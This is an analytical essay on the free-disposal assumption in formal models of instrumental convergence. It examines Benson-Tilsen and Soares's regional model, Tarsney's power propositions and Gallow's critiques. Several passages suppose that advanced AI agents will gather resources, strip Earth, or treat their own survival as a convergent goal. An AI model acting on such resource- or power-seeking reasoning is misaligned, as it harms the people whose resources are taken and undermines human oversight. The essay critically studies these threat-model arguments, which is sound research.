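# The free-disposal assumption in formal models of convergent resource acquisition

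## What free disposal means and how the regional model works

Free disposal, a term from economics, is the assumption that an agent can discard or ignore any surplus without loss. The surplus is whatever resources the agent holds beyond what its best plan uses. For example, suppose an agent's only job is to close a sluice gate, which takes two units of energy, and it receives four. Under free disposal, it can ignore the extra two units and be exactly as well off as if it had received only two. But if the extra units are stored in a battery that overheats unless cooled, the agent must spend effort cooling or draining the battery, or accept the damage. It is then worse off than if it had received only two units. Whatever an agent loses by holding, discarding or ignoring its surplus is called a disposal cost.

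The assumption also matters outside the theory of markets. Some formal models conclude that agents with almost any goal will gather resources, partly on the grounds that extra resources can never make an agent worse off. The clearest example is *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016), which models a single agent allocating resources and actions across separate regions of a universe. The paper's opening argument depends on an assumption very similar to free disposal, though the paper never uses the term.

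### What free disposal leaves open

Free disposal is easily confused with related assumptions such as free storage, under which unused resources carry over to the next time step unchanged and at no cost. Food that rots away harmlessly overnight violates free storage but not free disposal, since its owner is no worse off than someone who never had the food. Spare bricks that sit on a building site for months without charge or decay satisfy free storage, but they violate free disposal if the builder has to pay for a truck to remove them before the client accepts the house. People confuse the two assumptions mainly because an agent that plans over many steps usually "ignores" a resource by keeping it.

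Free disposal is also different from a preference for more, because it concerns what a person is able to do rather than what they like. An introductory economics textbook from Macmillan starts from the assumption that for most goods more is better than less, or at least no worse, but notes that the 1,437th jelly bean might make the person who eats it sick. Economists call this turning point satiation. The textbook treats it as a minor problem because people can save extra jelly beans, trade them or give them away. It then separately assumes that consumers can discard unwanted goods at no cost.

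A little notation makes the relation exact. Write v(x) for the value of actually using x units, and let v(2) = 10 and v(4) = 7, so that using four units is worse than using two. An agent with free disposal can use any smaller amount y and drop the rest, so the value of *having* x units is

V(x) = the largest v(y) for any y between 0 and x.

Then V(4) is at least 10, even though v(4) is only 7. V can never fall as x grows, whatever the shape of v, because an agent with four units can use any amount it could have used with two. Free disposal can therefore replace the assumption that the agent prefers more. But it shows only that four units are weakly better than two, meaning at least as good in every case considered and possibly no better in any. To show that an agent would go out of its way to get the extra units, we also have to assume that there is something worth doing with them.

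Free disposal also doesn't make resources free to acquire. In the gate case the agent was given the energy, and an agent that had to dig for it might reasonably stop at two units. Economists use separate axioms for discarding goods and for producing them. *Producer Theory* (Oyama 2016), a set of lecture slides, describes a producer by the set Y of all feasible production plans. Each plan is a list of numbers, with inputs negative and outputs positive. Free disposal requires that if a plan y is in Y, then so is any plan y′ with y′ ≤ y. If a smelter can turn five units of ore into two of metal, the plan (−5, 2), then (−6, 1) is also feasible, because the smelter can discard the extra unit of ore and one unit of metal. A different axiom, "no free lunch", rules out any plan that yields output with no input. A producer can satisfy both axioms, which means it can discard goods freely but still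 needs inputs to make them.

The word "free" can blur this distinction. A 1966 theorem by Good shows that free information never has negative value for an agent that maximises expected utility. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) cites the theorem as a close relative of the claim that agents will tend to seek information. "Free" there means that the agent gives up nothing to get the information, which is different from being able to disregard it afterwards without giving up anything more.

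### The instrumental convergence thesis

A convergent instrumental goal is something useful as a means to a wide range of final goals. Omohundro (2007) introduced the idea to the discussion of artificial intelligence in *The Basic AI Drives*, arguing that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would have certain "drives", including one to acquire resources. A drive here is a tendency that is present unless someone explicitly counteracts it. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a March 2008 talk about the paper, gives the example of a chess-playing robot. Although nobody would build it to steal, a capable enough robot would try to take more space, time, free energy and matter unless its designers were very careful, because these help with almost any goal. In 2012 Nick Bostrom generalised this into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that many intelligent agents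 are likely to pursue certain things because attaining them would raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the claim that these things would help an agent from the claim that agents will in fact pursue them. Money would help most people with many of their goals, Thorstad observes, but it does not follow that they would rob a bank if they could get away with it. Free disposal bears only on the first claim, and it shows only that extra resources do not lower the chance of success, whereas Bostrom asserted that they raise it.

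Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe earlier arguments for convergent resource acquisition as purely philosophical, obvious to some readers and preposterous to others. Among the sceptics they list is Tipler, who asserted in 2015 that resources are so abundant that powerful agents will simply leave humanity alone. If there is plenty elsewhere, an agent that already has enough may have no reason to take the resources here, and saying that resources are generally useful does not answer this objection. A formal model can, because building one requires stating exactly when an agent would leave some part of the universe alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say their theorems are not difficult, and they credit the model's core idea to Benya Fallenstein.

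Careful writers have kept the thesis conditional. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, write that additional resources could acquire instrumental value for a system, depending on the system and its constraints. Thorstad notes that most later theorems on the subject build on a different model, by Alexander Turner and colleagues, in which power is roughly the ability to reach valuable states. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* counts money, energy and computing power as forms of power insofar as they make an agent more effective at whatever it sets out to do. The regional model is more convenient for studying disposal because it keeps the agent's stock of resources separate from the state of the world, so one can track what happens to unused resources.

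### Regions, resources and utility

The model starts with a universe of n regions. At each time step region i is in some state sᵢ, one of a finite set Sᵢ of possible states, and the agent chooses for each region an action aᵢ from a finite set Aᵢ. A transition function Tᵢ then gives the region's next state:

sᵢᵗ⁺¹ = Tᵢ(aᵢᵗ, sᵢᵗ)

The superscript t counts time steps. The function's only inputs are the action in region i and that region's present state, so nothing the agent does in one region can directly alter another. For the gate agent, region 1 is the gate, with the states "open" and "closed", and region 2 is a stretch of desert.

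The agent's pool of resources, written Rᵗ, connects the regions. The pool is a set of distinct items, so the four units of energy become four labelled tokens, R⁰ = {e₁, e₂, e₃, e₄}. Benson-Tilsen and Soares allow almost anything to count as a resource, including a machine or a technique, so surplus in this model could include unused techniques as well as unused fuel. They represent space travel by giving the agent only ineffective actions in a distant region until it has obtained and spent the right items.

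At each step the agent allocates resources from the pool Rᵗ to the regions, with the subset Rᵢᵗ going to region i. These subsets cannot overlap, any of them may be empty, and together they need not include the whole pool. In region i the agent must then choose an action from Aᵢ(Rᵢᵗ), the set of actions that Rᵢᵗ permits. For example, "close the gate" belongs to A₁({e₁, e₂}) but not to A₁(∅), the set of actions available in region 1 with no resources.

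One action, HALT, is always available and requires no resources, so an agent with no resources can still act in every region. Every strategy must finish with HALT in all regions at once. Tᵢ determines what happens to a region under HALT, just as it does under any other action, so the region may well change despite the action's name.

After the agent has acted, each region gives something back. A second function, Tᵢᴿ, takes the allocation, the action and the state of region i, and gives the set of resources now available from that region. This set may be larger than what the agent put in, or smaller, or empty. The next pool is then

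Rᵗ⁺¹ = (Rᵗ minus everything allocated) ∪ T₁ᴿ(R₁ᵗ, a₁ᵗ, s₁ᵗ) ∪ … ∪ Tₙᴿ(Rₙᵗ, aₙᵗ, sₙᵗ)

or, in words, the unallocated resources together with whatever each region returns. The bracketed term is free storage, written into the rules of the universe: an item that the agent leaves unallocated turns up in the next pool unchanged and without charge. (Because the rule joins sets, an item counts once however many regions return it, and anyone who wants to model quantities has to label each unit separately.) The gate agent allocates {e₁, e₂} to region 1, closes the gate and gets nothing back. It starts the next step with {e₃, e₄}, and halts.

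It remains to say what the agent is trying to achieve. Each region has its own utility function Uᵢ, which assigns a number to each state of that region, and the agent's total utility is the sum

U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

Benson-Tilsen and Soares apply this sum only to the final state of the universe. A strategy is the full sequence of actions and allocations. It is feasible if it obeys all the rules above, and the agent adopts a feasible strategy with the highest U. If several strategies tie, the model does not specify which one the agent picks. This matters because a weak advantage often shows up as a tie. Let the closed gate be worth 1, the open gate 0, and the desert 0 whatever its state. The agent scores 1 whether it starts with four tokens or two. The tokens e₃ and e₄ neither add to nor subtract from the sum, because U depends only on the states of regions and the pool is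 not a region.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, restates the model with one change, summing utility over every time step as well as every region. If the agent wants a gate closed, closing it on the tenth step is then worth less than closing it straight away, whereas in the original the two are worth the same. The change also affects whether disposal is free. Suppose surplus fuel leaks into a region the agent values, and the agent mops it up before the end using resources and steps it has to spare. In the original the leak doesn't affect total utility, but in the restatement it lowers utility at every step the fuel is there. The original matters more here because Benson-Tilsen and Soares's proofs are about that version.

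"Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" lists further idealisations. The agent stands outside the universe it acts on and is in effect omniscient about the consequences of its actions. Regions are independent apart from the shared pool of resources. The paper acknowledges that this independence is not entirely realistic, since physics has no built-in borders.

### Indifference, null actions and lunches

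The theorems are about what such an agent does in a region of the universe it is indifferent to. The agent is indifferent to a region when Uᵢ is constant, so that every state of the region has the same value. The gate agent is indifferent to the desert, where any arrangement of the sand scores 0. It acts there only to get resources to use elsewhere.

A null action yields no new resources from a region, that is, Tᵢᴿ(Rᵢ, aᵢ, sᵢ) ⊆ Rᵢ. Raking the sand into patterns is a null action. Closing the gate is also null, even though it is the agent's goal, because it returns no energy. A null action can therefore transform a region completely. A non-null action yields at least one item that the agent did not put in, though it may use up everything that the agent did put in. To exclude that kind of loss, the model defines an action as one that *preserves resources* when the region returns at least what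 it received, Tᵢᴿ(Rᵢ, aᵢ, sᵢ) ⊇ Rᵢ.

A cheap lunch combines the two ideas. It is a plan for one region in which every action preserves resources and at least one action is non-null, so the agent always gets back what it put in and at some point gets more. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give the example of solar panels, which take a lot of energy to make but later return it by collecting sunlight. The formal definition is stricter than this example suggests. Each action has to return everything put into it, so panels that take three years to return the energy used to make them count as a cheap lunch only if one time step lasts at least three years. A cheap lunch is *compatible* with the agent's plans for other regions if it uses only resources that those plans leave unallocated.

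A free lunch is a cheap lunch that needs no resources to start. For example, charged batteries lying in the desert are a free lunch if the agent can pick them up by an action in A₂(∅). This does not conflict with the economists' axiom on Oyama's list that forbids free lunches, because that axiom rules out output from no input at all, while the regional model counts only items from the agent's pool as inputs. The batteries came from the desert, and taking them changed its state. The agent is indifferent to the desert, so it does not count this change as a loss, but any people who live there and were relying on the batteries would.

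Benson-Tilsen and Soares introduce their theorems with a short informal argument. From the premise that "resources can only lead to more freedom of action, they are never detrimental", they infer that the agent will take any action that enlarges its pool of resources unless its utility function gives it a specific incentive not to. MIRI's *New paper*, the announcement of the work by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where both authors were based, adds the condition that the usefulness of the resources must outweigh the cost of extracting them. Neither statement mentions a cost of having the resources after acquiring them, which was the problem with the overheating battery. Extra resources may open up new plans, but they are harmless only if the agent can still carry out each of its old plans, to the same effect, while holding the extra resources.

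## The case that surplus resources can always be left unused

The main argument that extra resources are harmless is that an agent can always act as it would have without them. With four units of energy, the gate agent can carry out the best plan it had with two and leave the other two unused, or switch to a better plan if it finds one. The argument doesn't depend on what the agent wants, which makes it attractive to anyone trying to predict how agents with unknown goals will behave.

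The proof takes three lines. Write R for a smaller stock of resources and R′ for a larger stock that contains it. Let Π(R) be the set of plans the agent can carry out with R, let U(π) be the value of the result of plan π, and let V(R) be the highest U(π) for any plan in Π(R). Assume that every plan in Π(R) is also in Π(R′). Then:

1. Some plan π* in Π(R) is the best one there, so U(π*) = V(R).
2. Since Π(R) ⊆ Π(R′), the plan π* is also in Π(R′).
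3. V(R′) is the highest value of any plan in Π(R′), so V(R′) ≥ U(π*) = V(R).

The proof assumes option inclusion, meaning that everything achievable with fewer resources is still achievable, on the same terms, with more. The condition "on the same terms" is implicit in the notation, where U(π) depends on the plan but not on the resources the agent holds while carrying it out. Suppose the four units come in a battery that scorches the gatehouse, so that closing the gate is worth 1 to an agent with two units but only 0.8 to an agent with four. The agent with four units can still close the gate, so the plan is still in Π(R′), but line 3 no longer follows because the value of π* now depends on how many units the agent holds.

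For any one agent, the proof doesn't require full option inclusion. Only the agent's best plan, π*, has to remain available after the move from R to R′, because losing inferior plans would not make the agent worse off. But agents with different goals have different best plans, so a claim about agents with almost any goal requires almost every plan to remain available.

The argument also works when the agent is unsure what its actions will cause. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* represents an agent's situation as a decision tree, where the agent chooses some branches and chance determines the others. Each strategy produces a lottery (a probability distribution over final outcomes), and the tree's value is the highest expected utility of any lottery available in it. If a richer agent's tree offers every lottery in a poorer agent's tree, the richer agent's tree is at least as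 valuable under every utility function. For example, suppose one battery gives the agent an 80% chance of closing the gate, and a spare raises this to 95%. The spare benefits an agent that wants the gate closed, and an agent that wants it open is no worse off because it can leave both batteries unused. The argument doesn't show which tree is more valuable when neither contains all the other's lotteries, as in a choice between a boat and a truck.

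### The conditions on the inequality

Sienicki and Sienicki, in their October 2026 analysis of how AI could cause a catastrophe, give a version of the argument with its conditions spelled out. They compare policies, which are rules for what to do in each situation. V_M(π | h) is the expected value of following policy π in an environment model M, starting from a history h. If Π₁ and Π₂ are nonempty sets of feasible policies with Π₁ ⊆ Π₂, then

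sup V_M(π | h) over π in Π₂ ≥ sup V_M(π | h) over π in Π₁

Here "sup" (supremum) is the smallest number that no policy's value exceeds. It replaces the maximum because an infinite set of policies may not contain a best one.

Sienicki and Sienicki require the environment model, the objective and the history to be the same on both sides. They also require existing options to keep their values and to remain available without additional cost. These conditions exclude several ways in which a resource could do harm:

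- **Environment:** a battery that heats the gatehouse changes the environment.
- **Objective:** if the agent's owners see its new supplies and give it a different job, the objective has changed.
- **History:** an agent that spent a week digging for fuel has a different history from one that stayed at the gate, which may have flooded in the meantime.
- **Cost:** if the agent owes a storage fee on every unit it holds, it can still close the gate, but only after paying.

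The requirement that options keep their values adds nothing to the mathematics, because V_M(π | h) is a single number for each policy once M, the objective and h are fixed. Stating it separately is still useful because people describe plans loosely when they apply the inequality. For example, they might call a plan "close the gate" whether or not there is a hot battery in the gatehouse. In the formal notation, the two cases have different environments, and the inequality doesn't compare them.

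Sienicki and Sienicki warn that acquiring resources in practice may change the environment, take time or provoke responses that make the resources less valuable. They say that anyone assessing an acquisition has to count these effects and cannot treat it as if it only added options. The inequality therefore compares two agents in the same position, one of which has more options, rather than an agent that acquires resources and one that doesn't.

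The inequality need not be strict, so the extra options may be worth nothing. It also doesn't show that a trained system would use them well. The supremum is the best an agent could do with the options it has, but a system that chooses sensibly between two options might choose badly among two hundred. It would then do worse with more options, even though the inequality still held.

### Resources that only permit actions

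A theorem in *Resource Allocation Among Agents with MDP-Induced Preferences* (Dolgov and Durfee, 2006) shows what else the free-disposal assumption rules out in a large class of models. The paper uses Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between states and each action brings a reward and leads to the next state with fixed probabilities. In the paper's version, each action requires certain resources but doesn't use them up, as a delivery requires a truck. The value of a bundle of resources is the expected reward of the best policy that requires nothing outside the bundle, with later rewards counting for less.

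The running example is a delivery company that can obtain a truck, a forklift and a mechanic. Delivering appliances requires the truck and the forklift, and it wears the truck out. After a year, the truck has a 10% chance of breaking down each year unless the company services it. Repairing a broken truck requires the mechanic, but servicing a working one does not. A company that starts with a truck in good condition therefore does best to service it in time, and never needs the mechanic. The truck and forklift together are worth 95.3 to the company, and so are all three resources. The mechanic could be valuable if the truck might be broken at the start, but in this model having the mechanic never makes the company worse off, whatever the starting point.

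The model's budget constraint counts only the resources that the chosen policy uses, so an idle mechanic costs nothing, whereas a real one would still draw a salary. The budget is 8, of which the truck takes 2, the forklift 3 and the mechanic 4, so a policy that used all three would exceed it. Dolgov and Durfee acknowledge that their model "implies free disposal", and they rely on this in designing an auction for the resources. They also remark that without limits such as the budget, the single agent's problem would be trivial, because taking every potentially useful resource would always be best.

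The theorem concerns bundles of n types of indivisible resource, with up to m units of each. Dolgov and Durfee prove that for any utility function f that never falls when a bundle gets larger, some decision process of this kind gives every bundle exactly the value that f does. A modeller who assumes free disposal can therefore still represent, for example, a left shoe that is worthless without the right one, or a second truck that adds nothing to the first.

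Dolgov and Durfee prove this by constructing the process. It has one state for each of the (m + 1)ⁿ bundles, plus a final state. The agent starts in the state for the empty bundle, and at each step it either adds one unit of some resource or stops. Adding the jth unit of a resource requires the agent to have j units of it, so the agent can't go beyond the bundle it has. Stopping in the state for bundle z gives a reward of f(z), scaled up to cancel the discount for the steps taken to get there. Because f never decreases, building its whole bundle and then stopping is an optimal policy for the agent, so the bundle's value equals f of that bundle. Dolgov and Durfee say the construction has little practical use because it can be enormous. A hundred resources with one unit of each would need 2¹⁰⁰ + 1 states.

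The same construction shows why these models cannot represent a harmful resource. Suppose there is one type of resource, with f(0) = 0, f(1) = 10 and f(2) = 7, so the second unit does harm. An agent with two units can add the first, stop there and collect 10, so two units have a value of 10 in the process instead of the intended 7. No other construction can avoid this, because a bundle in these models only permits actions, and a larger bundle permits every action a smaller one does. Rewards and transition probabilities don't depend on unused resources. Option inclusion therefore holds in every model of this kind and, by the copying argument, value never falls as the bundle grows. These models can represent exactly the utility functions that never fall as the bundle grows.

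A model can represent a harmful resource only if the agent's stock can do more than permit actions. For example, a full warehouse might leave no room to work, or a heavy load might make a truck more likely to break down. In the regional model, unallocated items stay in the pool and have no such effects. A modeller could instead make an overheating battery part of a region's state, where it could do damage, but the model would then not count it among the agent's resources.

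Dolgov and Durfee's theorem helps anyone who wants to assume free disposal, because the assumption excludes only harmful resources. But the theorem is not evidence that real resources are harmless, since the modeller excludes harmful ones before the proof starts. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow similarly objects to defining power as an ability that requires giving nothing up, because such an ability could never be a disadvantage.

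### Informal defences

*A Prince, a Pauper, Power, Panama*, a short blog post, also defends the view, but without a formal model. In its example, a prince and a pauper trade places. The prince can put on rags without anyone's permission, but the pauper can live as a prince only because the prince allows it. The post argues more generally that someone with resources and power can give them up and live in the woods, while getting from the woods to wealth and power took the whole history of civilisation. This directly defends free disposal, because it holds that a richer person can always choose the poorer life.

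The asymmetry also gives an agent a reason to hold on to a surplus when it isn't sure what it will need. It can discard the surplus later, but it may be unable to get it back. (This relies on free storage as well, since an agent that pays to store things might prefer to discard them now.)

However, the copying argument works only if the prince can leave his wealth behind without being worse off for it. When he goes to the woods, he has to end up exactly as well off as someone who had always lived there, so he can't lose days on the journey or have anyone looking for him when he arrives. The post's claim that being rich and powerful "almost never works against you" is weaker than Benson-Tilsen and Soares's claim that resources are never detrimental. The weaker claim may be enough to predict what most agents will do, but it can't support an inequality that is supposed to hold in every case.

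One might reply that a more capable agent would find easier ways to discard things. Gallow reports a similar suggestion, made in conversation, that a superintelligence would find it much easier than humans do to acquire resources, and so would be more willing to acquire them. The suggestion is plausible for disposal too, because the copying argument also applies to methods of disposal. If an agent learns a new way to drain a battery and can still use the old ways, its easiest method cannot be harder than before.

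But a cost that falls need not reach zero, so the reply supports only the weaker claim that disposal costs will be small. Even that doesn't follow if the surplus grows too. Suppose greater capability cuts the cost of discarding each unit to a tenth but leaves the agent with a hundred times as many units to discard. Its total disposal cost is then ten times higher. As Gallow said in answer to the original suggestion, a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so claims about how high its costs are also assume something about its desires. An agent that wants the desert kept pristine cannot dump fuel there at low cost, however capable it is.

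Another defence is that the claim was always about *net* resources. In their closing discussion, Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that an AI system with no preferences about a region will strip it "whenever doing so yields net resources". On this reading, an overheating battery is not a counterexample, because the net figure already subtracts the resources used to cool it. If the battery holds four units and cooling takes one, the agent gains three.

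This replaces free disposal with a weaker claim, because it allows surplus to have a cost and applies only when the gain is larger. A defender also has to subtract costs in terms of what the agent values, not in units of energy. Suppose the agent can do only one thing at a time, and the battery needs cooling just when the gate needs closing. The agent ends up with three more units of energy and an open gate. With costs measured by what the agent values, the claim becomes that an agent will take resources when doing so is worth more to it than all the costs, including disposal costs. That is true of any agent that maximises utility, but it leaves open how often the condition holds. If disposal costs have a known upper limit, it is still possible to prove results for cases where the gain exceeds that limit.

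Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that the gain from Earth would be large. Each square metre of land receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day, and plants and other living things hold about another 10⁸ joules per average square metre. They also say that anyone who argues, as Tipler does, from the far greater energy available elsewhere would have to show that stripping the Earth as well would take more resources than it yielded. These figures make it hard to believe that an advanced agent would use more energy collecting Earth's resources than it got from them. But they don't show how much the extra energy is worth to an agent that already has enough from the asteroids, or what holding or discarding it would require.

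A defender could also say that an agent need only take what it can use, as the company in Dolgov and Durfee's model does when it chooses which resources to obtain. If an agent can always decline resources without penalty, being offered more can't hurt it. This assumption is weaker than free disposal, which concerns resources the agent already has. It doesn't cover a surplus the agent receives without choosing to, or one it must take to get what it needs, as when energy comes only in four-unit batteries and the agent needs two units. It is also an awkward defence for anyone who wants to show that agents will gather resources, since an agent that takes only what it needs will leave the rest.

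Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an article from an online reference site, accepts that an unusual kind of agent might well take only the minimum resources. The agent must be designed to limit its impact on the world and have goals it can satisfy within a bounded region of space and time using bounded effort. According to Arbital, engineers would have to build such an agent deliberately, and if they failed they would get the default, an agent that wants more.

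According to Arbital, other agents will use every available joule if, for every plan, there is another plan that uses one more joule and has higher expected utility. This condition is easy to believe of an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible. Arbital argues that it also holds for an agent that only wants to keep a single button pressed. If the agent's current plan has a 0.999 chance of success, it could use the energy of another star to protect the button and raise the chance to 0.9999.

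If this condition holds, the agent never has surplus energy, so whether it could discard a surplus for free doesn't matter. Arbital's argument therefore replaces free disposal with an assumption about the agent's goals and situation. That assumption is false for the gate agent in the regional model, because that agent knows exactly what its actions will do. Once it has a plan that is certain to leave the gate closed, another joule cannot improve its chances. A real-world agent would rarely be so certain, and might always see some further risk to guard against. But the condition is about net expected utility, so each extra joule has to reduce the risk to the gate by more than the equipment needed to collect and store it increases that risk.

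## The charge that the claim is trivial or false, and its defence as an idealisation

The claim that resources are useful once every cost has been subtracted risks being trivially true. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) turns this worry into a dilemma for the claim that power is useful to almost any agent. If power is the ability to pursue one's ends effectively without incurring costs, then more power is never a disadvantage, but only because of what "cost-free" means. The same is true of cost-free birthday candles and a cost-free ability to dance the Macarena, yet nobody predicts that superintelligent machines will seek either. If power instead means having more options, the claim has some content, but Gallow thinks it is sometimes false, because more options take more deliberation and can provoke resentment and competition.

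Gallow cites Benson-Tilsen and Soares as an example of defining power by options. This reading is fair because their paper, though about resources, treats them as useful for the actions they make possible. The harms that Gallow lists can't arise in the regional model, where the agent finds its best strategy without effort and there is nobody else to resent it. The objection therefore applies to the model's assumptions, not its proofs. A defender could stipulate that choosing among options and holding resources are both free, but this again relies on the word "free", so the birthday candles example would apply again.

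The free-disposal assumption raises the same problem. Surplus that can be discarded freely does no harm, by definition. The claim that real surplus can be discarded freely is not trivial, and it may well be false.

Appealing to the agent's intelligence doesn't help either. Gallow replies that costs depend on what an agent wants, which is especially awkward for people who accept Bostrom's orthogonality thesis that an agent of any intelligence could have any desires. If we can't infer anything about an agent's desires from its intelligence, we can't infer that its costs are low.

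### Whether the surplus is part of the outcome

Gallow also distinguishes two ways of describing a decision. In a "small world" decision, different choices can lead to the same outcome. In a "grand world" decision they can't, because the description of each outcome includes the agent's choice, which the agent may care about. Gallow says many formal treatments of instrumental convergence, including Benson-Tilsen and Soares's, assume small worlds, and argues that real agents face grand ones.

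The distinction matters for free disposal because the regional model leaves the pool out of the utility function, so "gate closed, no spare energy" and "gate closed, two spare units" count as the same outcome for the agent. In a grand world they are different outcomes, and the agent may prefer either.

Without free disposal, a richer agent can be worse off than a poorer one. Suppose the poorer agent can bring about either of two outcomes and the richer agent any of four, and all we know about their preferences is that they are the same. If the richer agent can reproduce both of the poorer agent's outcomes exactly, it is never worse off. But if the surplus always leaves some trace, all six outcomes are different, and each is equally likely to be the favourite. The richer agent is then better off with probability 2/3 and worse off with probability 1/3.

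This fits Gallow's results. If we sample an agent's desires at random, it is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts. But over a series of decisions, the agent is more likely than not to choose a path that offers more choices later. In one example, the agent can take today's prize or wait for a different one tomorrow, and the game ends when it takes a prize. With ten prizes, the first has a one in ten chance of being the agent's favourite, so the agent will probably wait. Gallow warns against reading this as a bias towards power or survival, because an agent that can play Russian roulette again each time it survives also gets more choices by playing.

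### Power as a set of lotteries

Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* answers Gallow with definitions of power that don't mention costs. The definitions compare decision trees by the lotteries they offer, and L(t) is the set of all lotteries that tree t offers. The number of possible outcomes is finite and at least three. An agent can choose its strategy at random, so if two lotteries are in L(t), every mixture of them is too.

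To represent ignorance about what the agent wants, Tarsney gives it a randomly generated utility function. Any probability distribution will do for generating it, provided it meets three conditions:

- **Symmetry:** swapping the utilities of different outcomes gives an equally likely utility function.
- **Regularity:** the distribution doesn't rule out any range of utility functions in advance.
- **Non-uniformity:** the probability that the agent values every outcome equally is zero.

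A "random agent" has such a utility function, maximises expected utility and breaks ties at random.

Proposition 1 concerns power as inclusion, where tree A gives more power than tree B if L(A) contains all of L(B) and something else. Given a choice between the two trees, a random agent is more likely to choose A, though not certain to.

The copying argument shows that no agent strictly prefers B. To complete the proof, Tarsney shows that some agents strictly prefer A. This step starts with a lottery that is in L(A) but not in L(B). L(B) includes all mixtures of its members, so it has no dents or holes, and by a standard theorem of geometry a flat surface can separate it from this lottery. That surface corresponds to a utility function that ranks the lottery above everything in L(B). Slightly different utility functions do so too, and by regularity these functions together have positive probability.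 A random agent therefore has some chance of strictly preferring A, and otherwise is indifferent and tosses a coin.

Proposition 2 concerns power as interiority, which requires L(B) to lie in the interior of L(A), so that from any lottery in L(B) one can move a little way in every direction without leaving L(A). A random agent then chooses A with probability 1. The proof starts from the agent's best lottery in L(B) and moves a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. If the shift is small enough, the new lottery is still in L(A), and it has higher expected utility. This works for every agent that is not indifferent between all outcomes.

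### A three-outcome example

Suppose a gate can end up open, half-open or closed. With basic equipment, the agent gets the position it aims for with probability 60%, and each of the other two with probability 20%. Adding a counterweight raises the 60% to 80% only when the agent aims to close the gate, while adding a large battery raises it to 80% for any position. Whenever the target position has an 80% chance, the other two have 10% each.

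Suppose keeping the extra item risks a malfunction that leaves the gate in any of the three positions with equal probability. This risk is a disposal cost for every agent that prefers some positions to others, because a malfunction takes away the agent's control over the gate.

| Resources | Risk of malfunction | Best chance of open | Best chance of half-open | Best chance of closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
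| Basic equipment | none | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| With counterweight | none | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| With counterweight | 3% | 59.2% | 59.2% | 78.6% |
| With large battery | none | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| With large battery | 30% | 66% | 66% | 66% |
| With large battery | 60% | 52% | 52% | 52% |

The counterweight gives power as inclusion only under free disposal. An agent that wants the gate open has no use for the counterweight, but is no worse off if it can leave it in a corner and keep its 60% chance. With a 3% risk of malfunction, however, no strategy gives the agent more than a 59.2% chance. The larger set of lotteries then no longer contains the smaller one, so Proposition 1 doesn't apply.

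Any risk above zero has this effect, and it can reverse the prediction. Suppose we draw the utility of each position independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, as Tarsney suggests for exact calculations. Without a malfunction risk, about 39% of agents strictly prefer to have the counterweight and the other 61% are indifferent. Half of the indifferent agents take it, so a random agent takes it with probability 69%. With the slightest risk, all the indifferent agents turn it down and the probability falls to 39% or less, so most agents now refuse it. The probability jumps because so many agents were indifferent, whereas Tarsney remarks that the probability of a random agent's choice varies continuously with the lotteries on offer.

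The large battery gives power as interiority, and in this case a small disposal cost does not change the choice. Even with a 30% risk of malfunction, the agent has a 66% chance of getting whichever position it wants, compared with 60% from the basic equipment. Every agent with a preference among the positions still takes the battery if the risk is below three in seven, or about 43%, and refuses it if the risk is higher. Tarsney similarly argues that any agent with a preference among the outcomes will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to acquire a position that is more powerful in the sense of interiority.

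Proposition 2 guarantees a margin but doesn't specify its size. Its condition is also harder to meet than it looks, because every lottery in the smaller set must give every outcome some chance. If the agent can already close the gate with certainty, the probability can't go any higher, so no larger set of lotteries can have that lottery in its interior. In the regional model, the agent knows exactly what each action will do, so every strategy that doesn't randomise leads to one outcome for certain, and Proposition 2 never applies. Extra resources can therefore give the agent power there only as inclusion, which leaves no margin for disposal costs.

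The same difficulty arises if surplus can cause something that otherwise wouldn't happen. Suppose the large battery might set fire to the gatehouse, and there is no risk of fire without it. The basic lotteries all give fire a probability of zero, so they aren't in the interior of any larger set. An agent that cares only slightly about the gate's position but hates fire would refuse the battery because of even a tiny risk of fire. A disposal cost leaves every agent's choice unchanged only if it is small and consists of outcomes the agent was already risking.

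Tarsney acknowledges a related limit. If agents can have preferences about their own actions, some might dislike seeking power enough to refuse it however useful it is, so no goal would be convergent for every agent. But Tarsney suggests that the weaker tendency might survive, since someone who knows nothing about an agent has no more reason to expect it to dislike power than to like it. The example of the six outcomes supports this, because the richer agent lost its guarantee of doing at least as well but was still more likely to be better off.

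### What the propositions cover

Tarsney argues that the two propositions are useful because they cover several more specific goals, including survival. A dead agent has only one lottery available, namely whatever happens without it, and a living agent could also get that lottery by doing nothing. Tarsney calls this a modest idealisation. It is free disposal applied to the agent's own existence, since it assumes that an idle agent affects the world no more than a dead one. Something similar holds for resources such as money and energy if they make the agent better at achieving any end at all, but Tarsney says this requires rather more idealisation.

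Tarsney also concedes that real agents will rarely if ever face options that inclusion or interiority can rank. Most choices open up some possibilities and close off others, so neither set of lotteries contains the other. Tarsney proves that no measure of power that ranks every pair of situations can predict what a random agent will tend to choose. The proof compares two kinds of power over three outcomes. One lets the agent eliminate any outcome and get the other two with probability 1/2 each. The other lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the others.

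If two outcomes are worth 1 to an agent and the third is worth 0, eliminating the bad one gives the agent 1, while raising the probability of a good one gives it only 4/5. If only one outcome is worth 1, eliminating a bad one gives 1/2, while raising the probability of the good one gives 3/5. A random agent is therefore more likely to choose elimination only if agents that value two of the outcomes are more common than agents that value one. We can't tell which are more common if we know nothing about the agents' goals. This problem would remain even if disposal were always free.

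### The comparison with free information

Tarsney replies that a result about an ideal case can still be informative, and the main comparison is with Good's theorem that free information never has negative value. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea to a 1931 paper by Hosiasson and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey.

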